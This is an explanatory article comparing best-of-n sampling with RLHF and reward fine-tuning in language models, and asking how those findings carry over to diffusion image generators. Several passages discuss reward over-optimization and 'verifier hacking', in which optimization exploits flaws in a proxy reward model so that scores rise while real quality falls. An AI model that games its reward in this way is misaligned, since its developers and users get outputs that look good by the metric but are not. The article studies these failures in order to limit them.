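# Do best-of-n and RLHF comparisons in language models tell us about image generation?

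## Best-of-n, RLHF and diffusion models: what is being compared

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways to improve a generative model's outputs after its main training. Both use a second model, called a reward model, to score each output. In best-of-n, the generator produces n outputs and the user receives the one with the highest score. In RLHF, an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more common. The best-known comparisons of the two methods come from language models. Image generators work differently, but their developers can use a reward model in the same two ways.

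Both methods start from a base model, the generator before anyone applies a reward to it. RLHF papers often call it the reference model.

### Reward models and verifiers

Nobody can write down a formula for a good picture or a helpful answer, but comparing two of them is much easier, so developers train reward models on comparisons. Given the prompt "six keys on a table", for example, a base image model may well produce five keys or seven. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) lists specified counts and colors among the things that text-to-image models of the time often got wrong. To build a reward model, developers show people pairs of images for each of many prompts and ask which image in each pair is better. They then use these choices to fit a network that takes a prompt and an image and outputs a single number.

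The usual fitting rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) presents as the standard for text. It sets the probability that a person prefers output A to output B at 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%. Adding ten to every score would leave these predictions unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

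"Verifier" is a broader term than "reward model". Lambert quotes the paper behind GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where the word means a language model trained to label solutions as correct or incorrect. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any function that takes a generated image, and optionally the prompt, and returns a score. That includes a reward model, as well as a vision-language model that answers yes or no when asked whether the image shows six keys.

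### One prompt, two methods

Suppose the base model draws exactly six keys in 20% of its attempts, and the verifier counts perfectly, giving 1 for six keys and 0 for anything else. Best-of-n fails only if all n attempts fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 49% with three images and 97% with sixteen. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a single image requested afterward still has a 20% chance of being right. No value of n would help if the base model never drew six keys. If the verifier could not count, best-of-n would return whichever image the verifier happened to score highest.

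RLHF does its extra work during training, before the user requests an output. The training program samples outputs from the current model, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. It then repeats the process with the updated model. After training, the user generates one output without needing a reward model. Fan and colleagues applied this method to the image generator Stable Diffusion, using ImageReward, an existing reward model trained on human assessments of images. The broader term "reward fine-tuning" is useful for image generators because it covers any training of the weights to raise a reward, including methods with no counterpart in ordinary RLHF.

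### What RLHF maximizes

A program that maximized the reward and nothing else would run into trouble, because the reward model is only an estimate of what people like. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, describe the risk: the model may drift far from where it started and exploit the reward model's weaknesses rather than improve. The standard remedy is to charge for distance. RLHF looks for the output distribution p that maximizes

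expected reward under p − β × KL(p ‖ p_base)

where p_base is the base model's distribution, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and β is a positive number that sets the price of moving.

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. KL(p ‖ p_base) is the average of ln(p(x)/p_base(x)) over outputs x drawn from p, measured in nats. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

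In the example, suppose training raises the share of six-key images from 20% to 50%, so the share of wrong counts falls from 80% to 50%. The KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.458 − 0.235, or about 0.22 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.19, so KL is not strictly a distance, although researchers often call it one. The table shows the full objective for four possible models, with β = 0.72.

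| Share of images with six keys | Expected reward | KL from base (nats) | Reward − 0.72 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the base model) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.61 | −0.16 |

At this price the perfect counter is the worst of the four. A smaller β would favor it more.

The best distribution has a simple form, and it is no accident that 50% comes out ahead:

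p*(x) = p_base(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here r(x) is the reward of output x, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies the base model's probability of each output by exp(r(x)/β), then divides by Z. With β at 0.72, the exponential factor is about four times as large for an image with six keys as for any other image. Four times 20% is 80%, which matches the 80% of images with wrong counts, so the split is even. With β at 0.2, the factor is about 148 times as large, and the share of correct images rises to 97%. The relative probabilities of the correct images don't change. If the base model produced brass keys on a wooden table twice as often as steel keys on a glass one, so does p*.

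The distribution p* maximizes the objective because, for any distribution p, the objective equals β ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is largest when the KL is zero, which happens only when p is p*. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, gives this argument for continuous outputs such as images, using a β that is the reciprocal of ours. Lambert derives the same formula for text. Both fields therefore have the same theoretical target, though a real training run only approximates it.

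Best-of-n produces a distribution close to this target, though it does not explicitly aim for it. In the key example the two can match exactly, because the reward has only two values. For every n there is some β at which p* contains the same share of six-key images, and for best-of-16 that β is about 0.2. With finer scores the methods differ, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the candidates, while exp(r/β) also depends on the gaps between their scores.

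A softened version of best-of-n removes this difference as n grows. It picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always taking the top one. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, show that the output of this soft best-of-n approaches the RLHF optimum with the same β for large n, provided that the reward is bounded. The result gives little indication of how large n has to be in practice, which depends on how rare good outputs are under the base model.

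### Tokens and latents

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The sampling program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Liu and colleagues write the probability of a whole answer as the product of its token probabilities.

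This means the KL penalty takes little compute to estimate. The training program samples an answer from the tuned model, subtracts each token's log-probability under the base model from its log-probability under the tuned model, and adds up the differences. If the tuned model gives "six" a probability of 0.6 and the base model gives it 0.3, that token contributes ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Averaging these sums over many answers gives an estimate of the KL.

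A diffusion model has no vocabulary. It learns to remove random noise that its trainers have added to images. To generate a new image, the sampler starts from an array of pure noise and removes the noise in steps. In many systems, including Stable Diffusion, this array is a latent, a compressed array of continuous numbers. The six keys first exist as a pattern in the latent, which a separate network, the decoder, turns into pixels at the end.

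*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a single sampling step as follows. The network estimates the clean latent from the noisy one, and the sampler moves part of the way toward that estimate. In its simplest example, going from noise level 10 to noise level 8 means keeping 80% of the current latent and mixing in 20% of the clean estimate. The network then makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner latent, and the process repeats until the noise level reaches zero. Coarse structure appears first and fine structure later.

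### Deterministic and stochastic samplers

The procedure just described is deterministic. Its one random ingredient is the starting noise, and the same noise with the same prompt always leads to the same image. A widely used sampler of this kind is DDIM. A stochastic sampler also adds a little fresh noise at every step, so two runs from the same start can end in different pictures. (The papers call the two kinds ODE and SDE samplers, after the ordinary and stochastic differential equations that they approximate.)

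Best-of-n works with either kind of sampler. With a deterministic sampler, choosing the best of n images is the same as choosing the best of n starting noises, which Ma and colleagues call random search.

Reinforcement learning makes some choices more probable and others less, so it needs a sampler whose choices have probabilities. Adding fresh noise at each denoising step meets this requirement, because the step becomes a random draw from a bell curve around the network's prediction. Fan and colleagues could then treat denoising as a chain of decisions, like writing a sentence. The current latent corresponds to the text so far, the next latent corresponds to the next token, and the reward arrives only with the finished image. They also kept the KL penalty, but had to compute it over the denoising steps, which gives only an upper bound on the KL between the distributions of finished images.

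Practitioners often train with a stochastic sampler and deploy with a deterministic one. For the base model, both samplers in principle yield the same distribution of final images. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, point out that the distributions can differ after reward fine-tuning. In one of their runs, the base model's average ImageReward score was 0.32, and the fine-tuned model scored 1.03 with the stochastic sampler and 0.92 with the deterministic one. Most of the gain remained with the deterministic sampler, but a comparison between fine-tuning and best-of-n should still specify which sampler produced the images.

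### Counting the cost

Running the network takes nearly all the compute in diffusion sampling, so researchers measure compute by the number of function evaluations (NFE), which Lai and colleagues define as evaluations per step times the number of steps. A simple sampler with 40 steps has an NFE of 40. Classifier-free guidance, a common technique that runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference, doubles this to 80. With the same settings, best-of-16 requires 1,280 evaluations and sixteen runs of the verifier for every prompt. A reward fine-tuned model still requires only 80 evaluations per image, but training it takes additional compute beforehand.

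Diffusion models can use more computing at inference by taking more denoising steps. Ma and colleagues note that the gains typically flatten after a few dozen steps, so they looked to selection as another way to use the computing. They cite the success of extra inference computing in language models as part of their motivation.

The argument for extending language-model results to images starts from the finding that best-of-n often does about as well as RLHF with the same reward model. RLHF's target distribution has the same formula whether the outputs are sentences or latents. Best-of-n needs only a generator that can produce several candidates and a verifier that can rank them, and both exist for images. If the argument holds, a developer who wants a picture of six keys on a table should be able to generate more images without changing the weights, keep the best one, and get roughly the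 result that reward fine-tuning would have given.

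## What language-model experiments found

### WebGPT

OpenAI published an early comparison of best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, fine-tuned versions of the language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

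The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser to find sources and write an answer, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This was their base model. They also asked people to compare pairs of answers to the same question, and trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons. They then tried to improve on the base model with best-of-n, using 4, 16 or 64 answers, and with reinforcement learning that included a KL penalty. Both methods used the same kind of reward model.

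Human judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to the base model's answers 68% of the time, and preferred answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to the base model's 58% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, these are leads of about 0.75 and 0.32 points, so best-of-64 gained more than twice as much. Drawing several answers from the RL model and keeping the best gave little improvement over best-of-n alone.

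Nakano and colleagues offered several possible reasons for the gap:

- Best-of-64 uses far more computing at inference, and many attempts may simply be better than one.
- The web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts the model can visit many more sites, and the reward model judges the results with hindsight.
- RL requires tuning of its training settings, and best-of-n does not.
- The reward model had learned mostly from answers by the imitation-trained model, with and without best-of-n selection. This may have made it harder for best-of-n to exploit than for RL.

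The reward model's training data limits how far the result generalizes, because a reward model trained on more answers from RL models might have narrowed the gap. To explain why combining the two methods added so little, the paper notes that both optimize against the same reward model, which RL in particular can easily exploit. RL also makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n with less to choose from.

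The size of any gain also depends on the baseline. When the researchers tuned the imitation-trained model more carefully, by adjusting how long it trained and how randomly it sampled, much of RL's advantage over it disappeared.

WebGPT also gave early evidence on how to divide a fixed amount of inference computing between model size and sampling. It was generally efficient to use some best-of-n sampling, but not too much. The efficient choices included 4 samples for a model with 760 million parameters, 16 for one with 13 billion, and 64 for the largest. Snell and colleagues studied this trade-off in more depth in 2024.

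### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

RLHF penalizes a model for its KL divergence from the base model, so a fair comparison seems to require the KL divergence for best-of-n too, which a simple formula gives.

An answer's rank, u, is the share of the base model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. An answer with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of them. If no two answers receive the same score, u for a random answer from the base model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

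Best-of-n returns the answer with the highest u. The chance that all n draws fall below a given u is uⁿ, so the highest draw has probability density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The base model's density is 1 everywhere. Best-of-n therefore makes an answer of rank u exactly n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the answers that best-of-n returns:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

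For the highest of n uniform draws, the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64, 5.91 for n = 1,000 and 10.00 for n = 60,000. Once n is large, doubling it adds only about 0.69 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is exact for continuous outputs under the no-ties assumption and an upper bound otherwise.

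The highest of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), which is also the selected answer's expected win rate, the probability that the reward model scores it above a fresh answer from the base model. For n = 64 that is 98.5%, but WebGPT's human judges preferred the best-of-64 answers only 68% of the time. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because people disagree with each other and no reward model could predict every choice. Another part presumably comes from answers that the reward model rated more highly than people did.

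### Proxy rewards and gold rewards

The proxy reward is the imperfect score that a method optimizes, while the gold reward is the score that represents what people actually want. Reward over-optimization means raising the proxy reward so far that the gold reward levels off or falls.

Tracking the gold reward through a whole optimization run would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score they defined as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They optimized a language model against each proxy, with best-of-n and with RL, and measured the gold score along the way.

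With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell as optimization against the proxy continued. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each method. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the curves are

best-of-n: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

RL: gold gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a describes how quickly the gold score improves and b describes how quickly over-optimization eats into the improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The RL curve flattens out more slowly. It returns to the base level at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL. (The authors caution that the RL formula probably fails very close to the base model, where its slope becomes infinite.)

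The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only afterward ran the experiment to n = 60,000, so the larger experiment was a real test of the formula. The formula predicted the result well.

Larger proxies and more training data both raised gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. A larger language model gained less from optimization because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller model's.

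Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Random error alone would not explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Then half of every point gained on the proxy is a real improvement, and the gold score keeps rising.

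### What the comparison with RL showed

"Best-of-n matches RL at comparable KL" is too loose a summary of these experiments and omits three of the paper's findings.

RL needed much more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement, and it began to over-optimize at a much higher KL. The KL of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, because every candidate comes from the base model. In RL, each update starts from the model produced by the previous one, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

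The methods looked more alike, though not identical, when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead of KL. RL initially needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score. Someone who stopped each method at its peak would therefore have preferred the RL model in this comparison.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also warns against using KL divergence to compare how much optimization different methods have done. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward. If it switched from American to British spelling, for instance, its KL from the base model could be large even though its answers were no more helpful. A small, well-aimed change can also alter a model's behavior substantially while adding little KL.

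Best-of-n and RL had a similar relationship between proxy and gold scores, but best-of-n used far less KL and RL had the higher peak. The main RL runs had no explicit KL penalty and mostly used default settings. Adding a penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score, though *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* cautions that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The gold reward also came from a language model rather than from people, so its mistakes may have resembled those of the proxies.

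### Why best-of-n gains so much for its KL

Best-of-n's low KL follows from how it reweights the base model's outputs, so it isn't specific to these experiments. The ideal RLHF solution reweights those outputs by exp(r/β), while best-of-n reweights them by n × uⁿ⁻¹, which equals n × exp((n − 1) × ln u). Best-of-n is therefore exactly the ideal RLHF solution for a different reward, ln u, with β equal to 1/(n − 1).

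The new reward puts outputs in the same order as the old one and changes only the spacing between them. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) showed that this spacing is nearly ideal for winning comparisons against the base model. Best-of-2 wins 66.7% of the time according to its own reward model, and the paper's formulas imply that no distribution with the same KL divergence from the base model could win more than about 67.6%. The gap shrinks as n increases from 2.

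The gap is larger when the goal is the average reward itself. Suppose the scores of the base model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying this distribution by exp(r/β) shifts it to the right by 1/β without changing its width. The KL between the two distributions is half the square of the shift, so the largest possible average gain for a given KL is √(2 × KL).

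For best-of-4, the KL is 0.636, so the optimum is √1.272, or 1.13. Best-of-4 itself averages 1.03, the expected maximum of four draws from a standard normal. The table extends the comparison to larger n.

| n | KL (nats) | Average gain from best-of-n | Largest possible gain at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

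Best-of-n achieves 91% of the possible gain at n = 4 and 94% at n = 1,000, but its returns diminish quickly. In the table, going from 64 samples to 1,000 takes almost sixteen times as much compute and adds 0.9 to the average reward, less than the first four samples added. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that gains can grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, provided that extreme rewards are no more common than under a bell curve. Even a better method would therefore have to move much further from the base model to avoid these diminishing returns.

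Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, reached a similar conclusion by studying a simplified language model that picks each token independently, with a reward that adds up over the tokens. As the answers get longer, and n grows exponentially with their length, the expected reward of best-of-n approaches that of the optimum with the same KL. They also proved that any method that comes close to the optimum's reward, without exceeding its KL, must have nearly the same output distribution as the optimum.

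Real language models don't pick tokens independently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, though the reward must still add up piece by piece. It also gives the condition under which best-of-n and the optimum coincide exactly for a single continuous output. The rewards must have a fixed maximum, and lower scores must become exponentially rarer the further they fall below it. In this case, the original reward already has the spacing of ln u.

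These theorems compare best-of-n with the ideal solution to the RLHF problem. A real training run can end far from that solution, as the RL runs of Gao and colleagues evidently did, given how much KL they used. Most of these results also assume that the reward is correct. They show that best-of-n raises a score efficiently, which is useful only if higher-scoring outputs are actually better.

### When the reward model is wrong

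Since 2025, theorists have paid more attention to imperfect rewards. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) asked how well any method can do if it can only sample from the base model and query a flawed reward model. The answer depends on how large the reward model's errors are and on coverage, or how often the base model already produces good answers.

Coverage is measured against a target distribution of good answers. The measure is the ratio of an answer's probability under the target to its probability under the base model, averaged over answers drawn from the target. A lower average means better coverage. If the target consists of the base model's correct answers, and the base model is right 1% of the time, the average is 100.

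Huang and colleagues proved that in the worst case every method falls short of the target by at least one quarter of the square root of C × ε², where C is the coverage number and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error. With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case shortfall is at least 0.25. The reward model makes only modest errors on ordinary outputs, but it can make much larger ones on the rare outputs that matter most, because those are a small share of what it was tested on.

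Best-of-n achieves the best possible guarantee only under a stricter form of coverage, which limits the ratio for every answer, not just on average. It also gets worse once n is too large. In one of the paper's experiments, on GSM8K, accuracy rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept improving. The paper proposes a more complicated selection method that limits how strongly it favors rare, high-scoring answers, and proves that its performance does not decline in this way.

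Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, viewed best-of-n more favorably. They argue that average reward is often the wrong measure, because reward models learn from comparisons and their numerical scores mean little in themselves. They instead judge a method by its win rate, and a reward model by how often it puts two typical answers in the wrong order. By these standards, best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen. They also point out that in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, whose paper Block co-wrote, well-tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed the more complicated method.

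The two papers disagree about what to measure, but neither supports raising n indefinitely. Sriraman and Block also find that a large n lets best-of-n exploit the reward model, and they offer a variant that prevents it. Soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random but gives higher-scoring ones better odds, is another partial remedy. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) find in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that it reduces over-optimization, especially when the proxy is poor. A developer still needs independent evidence of quality to decide when to stop raising n, because the proxy score will keep going up.

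### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Several groups have trained models to produce in one sample what best-of-n would have selected, to avoid generating n samples for every request. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta used best-of-n outputs in fine-tuning its language model Llama 2.

Gui and colleagues drew eight answers to each prompt from a model with 2.8 billion parameters, then trained the model on the best and worst of the eight. One part of their training objective makes the best answers more probable. The other part adjusts the ratio between the probabilities of the best and worst answers to its value under best-of-n. Imitating the best answers alone improved the model only marginally, but using both parts brought it much closer to real best-of-8. At win rates of around 85%, other preference-training methods changed the model more, and in some cases nearly doubled the average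 length of its answers.

The estimated KL barely reflected these changes in length, which is another reason to be cautious about using KL to compare methods. Because the same reward model defined the training preferences and judged the finished models, the experiment could show that a model had learned to imitate best-of-n but could not detect over-optimization.

*BOND* (Best-of-N Distillation) and *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* describe other ways to train a model toward the best-of-n distribution. *BOND* presents its method as a form of RLHF, so the two approaches that WebGPT compared are no longer clear alternatives. Nakano and colleagues had also suggested combining them differently, by using RL to directly optimize the answer that remains after selection. This would favor a model that produces one excellent answer among many poor ones over a model whose answers are all fairly good.

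Training and selection may need different amounts of data to reach the same target. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* compares them on a simplified problem in which a model generates strings of zeros and ones. If the class of models being trained includes one that fits the task perfectly, the data needed grows more slowly with output length for training on good outputs than for learning a reward model and using best-of-n. If no model in the class fits perfectly, training may lose this advantage.

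### Does RL find answers that sampling would miss?

A program can check the answers to many mathematics and programming tasks, so developers can use correctness as the reward. RL with such rewards has greatly improved language models' reasoning, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it better at producing answers that the base model could already find with enough attempts.

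*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing openly available base models with RL-trained versions of them on mathematics, programming and questions about images. It used pass@k, which counts a problem as passed if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This is the result that best-of-k would achieve with a perfect verifier.

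The RL-trained models were better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), as expected. But their advantage shrank as k increased, and the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, RL raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts declined.

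RL can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving some problems in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. The average success rate for one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 128 attempts, both models almost certainly solve A, but the chance of solving B at least once falls from 92% to 12% after RL.

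The ideal RLHF solution would not produce this pattern, because it raises the chance of success on every problem that the base model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, as in the six-key example. A decline on problem B is a side effect of actual training, which adjusts one set of weights for many problems at once. Yue and colleagues found that the six RL algorithms they tested differed little in this respect. On one set of mathematics problems, each trained model's single-answer accuracy was still more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256.

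The study also examined whether RL had introduced new reasoning. The base model could solve almost all the problems that the RL-trained model could, and it assigned fairly high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions. Training on a stronger model's outputs, by contrast, raised pass@k throughout.

A model may reach the right number by luck despite faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve. The base model had answered 25 of these correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions was sound. Programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests, showed the same pattern.

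This is good evidence about the models Yue and colleagues tested, but it does not establish a general limit on RL. The mathematics models had no more than 32 billion parameters, and the researchers left open whether RL-trained models would overtake the base model with much more training. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states the opposite conclusion for curriculum training, in which developers control the order or difficulty of the problems.

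The dispute is partly about what counts as reaching an answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would contain a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. If a base model needs a billion samples to solve a problem and a trained model needs ten, the base model could technically produce the solution, but no one could have found it with best-of-n.

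## Three views on what this shows about image generators

Researchers disagree about what the language-model experiments show about image generators. Some expect best-of-n to work as well for images as it did for text (the sampling view). Others expect the full benefit only in image generators that produce tokens (the token view). A third group thinks the experiments compared best-of-n with the wrong alternative for images, because image models allow a kind of training that text models do not (the gradient view). No single paper states every premise of these arguments, and some researchers accept parts of more than one.

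### The sampling view

Several groups took the idea directly from language models. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SANA 1.5*, cite the success of extra inference computing in text as their reason for drawing many images from their generator and keeping the best. Ma and colleagues borrowed their terms from language-model research. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, start from the same target distribution as RLHF. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

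1. The aim is to sample from the base model's distribution, reweighted by exp(r/β).
2. Best-of-n moves toward this target using only samples and their scores. The outputs can be discrete or continuous, and the reward can be any function at all.
3. The gain from best-of-n depends only on how rewards are distributed over the base model's samples.
4. Base image models already get difficult prompts right some of the time.
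5. Selection doesn't change the weights, so every image it returns is one that the base model could have produced. Reward fine-tuning costs additional training and ties the model to one reward.

If all this is true, a developer with a good verifier should see the same pattern in images as in text. Best-of-n should do about as well as training on the same reward, and extra samples should partly make up for a smaller model.

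The third premise is mathematical. The earlier results for best-of-n's win rate, KL divergence and average gain depend only on the scores, so they apply to images as well as essays.

The fourth premise is empirical, and selection helps little on any prompt for which it is false. Xie and colleagues think such prompts are uncommon. They compare a small image model to a careless student who can draw what the teacher asks for but often makes mistakes. Generating more images helps such a model, but adding denoising steps mostly does not, because an object that the sampler misplaces early tends to stay misplaced.

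The fifth premise is stronger than it may look, because best-of-n can make any kind of output at most n times as common as it is under the base model. If one base-model image in a million contains a strange texture that fools the reward model, at most one in 62,500 images selected with best-of-16 will contain it. Reward fine-tuning without a KL penalty has no such limit.

However, the premise holds better for individual images than for the collection. Ma and colleagues argue that individual images still look like the base model's output, but they acknowledge that selection shifts the mix toward images the verifier scores highly. They call the harmful cases "verifier hacking".

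Best-of-n also spends most of its computing on images that the user never sees. Singhal and colleagues propose Feynman-Kac steering to reduce this waste. It denoises several images in parallel, scores them at a few intermediate steps, and replaces weak candidates with copies of strong ones. To score an unfinished image, it can use the clean-image estimate, which is the model's one-step guess at the final result. The weights it applies along the way must multiply to exp(r/β) for the finished image. Under this condition, the method approaches the target distribution as the number of parallel images grows, even if the intermediate scores are poor, although it then needs more images.

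### The token view

Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, agree that best-of-n improves images. They place more weight on guided search, which builds an output in stages and uses a verifier to decide which partial versions to continue. In beam search, for example, the program keeps a few partial sequences, extends each in several ways, and again keeps only the best few. Their argument is:

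1. Best-of-n has steeply diminishing returns for images, as it does for text. The best score grows only with the logarithm of n.
2. Language models get more from their computing through guided search.
3. Guided search pays because sequences share prefixes. The model can process a shared beginning once and store the result for every continuation. Rejecting a bad beginning saves the cost of all its continuations.
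4. Autoregressive image models, which generate images as tokens, also have prefixes.
5. Diffusion models do not. Each denoising step changes the whole latent, so no part of the image is finished before the rest.

Token-based image models should therefore benefit from extra compute at inference much as language models do, while diffusion models should gain little from it beyond what best-of-n provides.

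Sharing prefixes reduces the computation needed to search with Infinity, the autoregressive model that Riise and colleagues used. Infinity generates an image in 13 stages, from a coarse token map to a fine one, with one network evaluation per stage. Drawing 195 separate images therefore takes 195 × 13, or 2,535, evaluations. One version of their beam search also produces 195 images, by completing 15 candidates at each stage. Each candidate takes 13 evaluations to complete at the first stage, 12 at the second, and one at the last. These add up to 91, so the search takes 15 × 91, or 1,365, evaluations, which is 46% fewer. The later candidates also build on partial images that have already led to good complete ones.

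The fifth premise is the most open to challenge. A program can stop a diffusion sampler halfway, make several copies of the latent, and finish each copy with different noise, so the first half is computed only once. Feynman-Kac steering and one of the search methods that Ma and colleagues tested do something similar. The misplaced objects that Xie and colleagues describe also suggest that early denoising steps settle an image's layout, much as a prefix settles the start of a sentence.

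A more defensible version of the premise is that half-denoised latents are hard to search well, even though they can share computation. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, simple random search often did better than search along the denoising path. Riise and colleagues take this to suggest a "fundamental incompatibility between continuous latent spaces and discrete search algorithms". Ma and colleagues offer a narrower explanation, which is that their more elaborate methods search only near their starting points and so take longer to reach high scores.

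### The gradient view

The gradient of a reward shows how the score would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate it, works backward from the score through every operation that produced the output. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, point out that this is possible for most diffusion models but not for language models. The argument built on this difference is:

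1. A language model's answer consists of discrete tokens. A tiny change in the weights can make "six" slightly more probable, but the sampled word is still either "six" or something else. The reward therefore has no useful gradient through the sampled answer.
2. RLHF has to work out which choices helped by scoring many answers, which gives noisy estimates.
3. In a diffusion model, the denoising steps and the decoder are smooth functions, and so are most reward models. Backpropagation can follow the score all the way back to the generator's weights.
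4. The gradient contains far more information than the score alone.
5. The same gradient can also steer a single image at inference, for example by adjusting its starting noise.

The language experiments compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which could not use this information. On the gradient view, those experiments therefore show little about how best-of-n compares with the best ways of training an image model.

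The fourth premise is the most important. A color image of 512 × 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. Reinforcement learning receives a single score for the whole image, while the gradient measures how that score would change with each number. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) objects that earlier methods ignored the gradient even though it was available. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) says that when the gradient is available, "using reinforcement learning discards useful information". A survey, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), also concludes that gradient-based training is faster and often gives better results.

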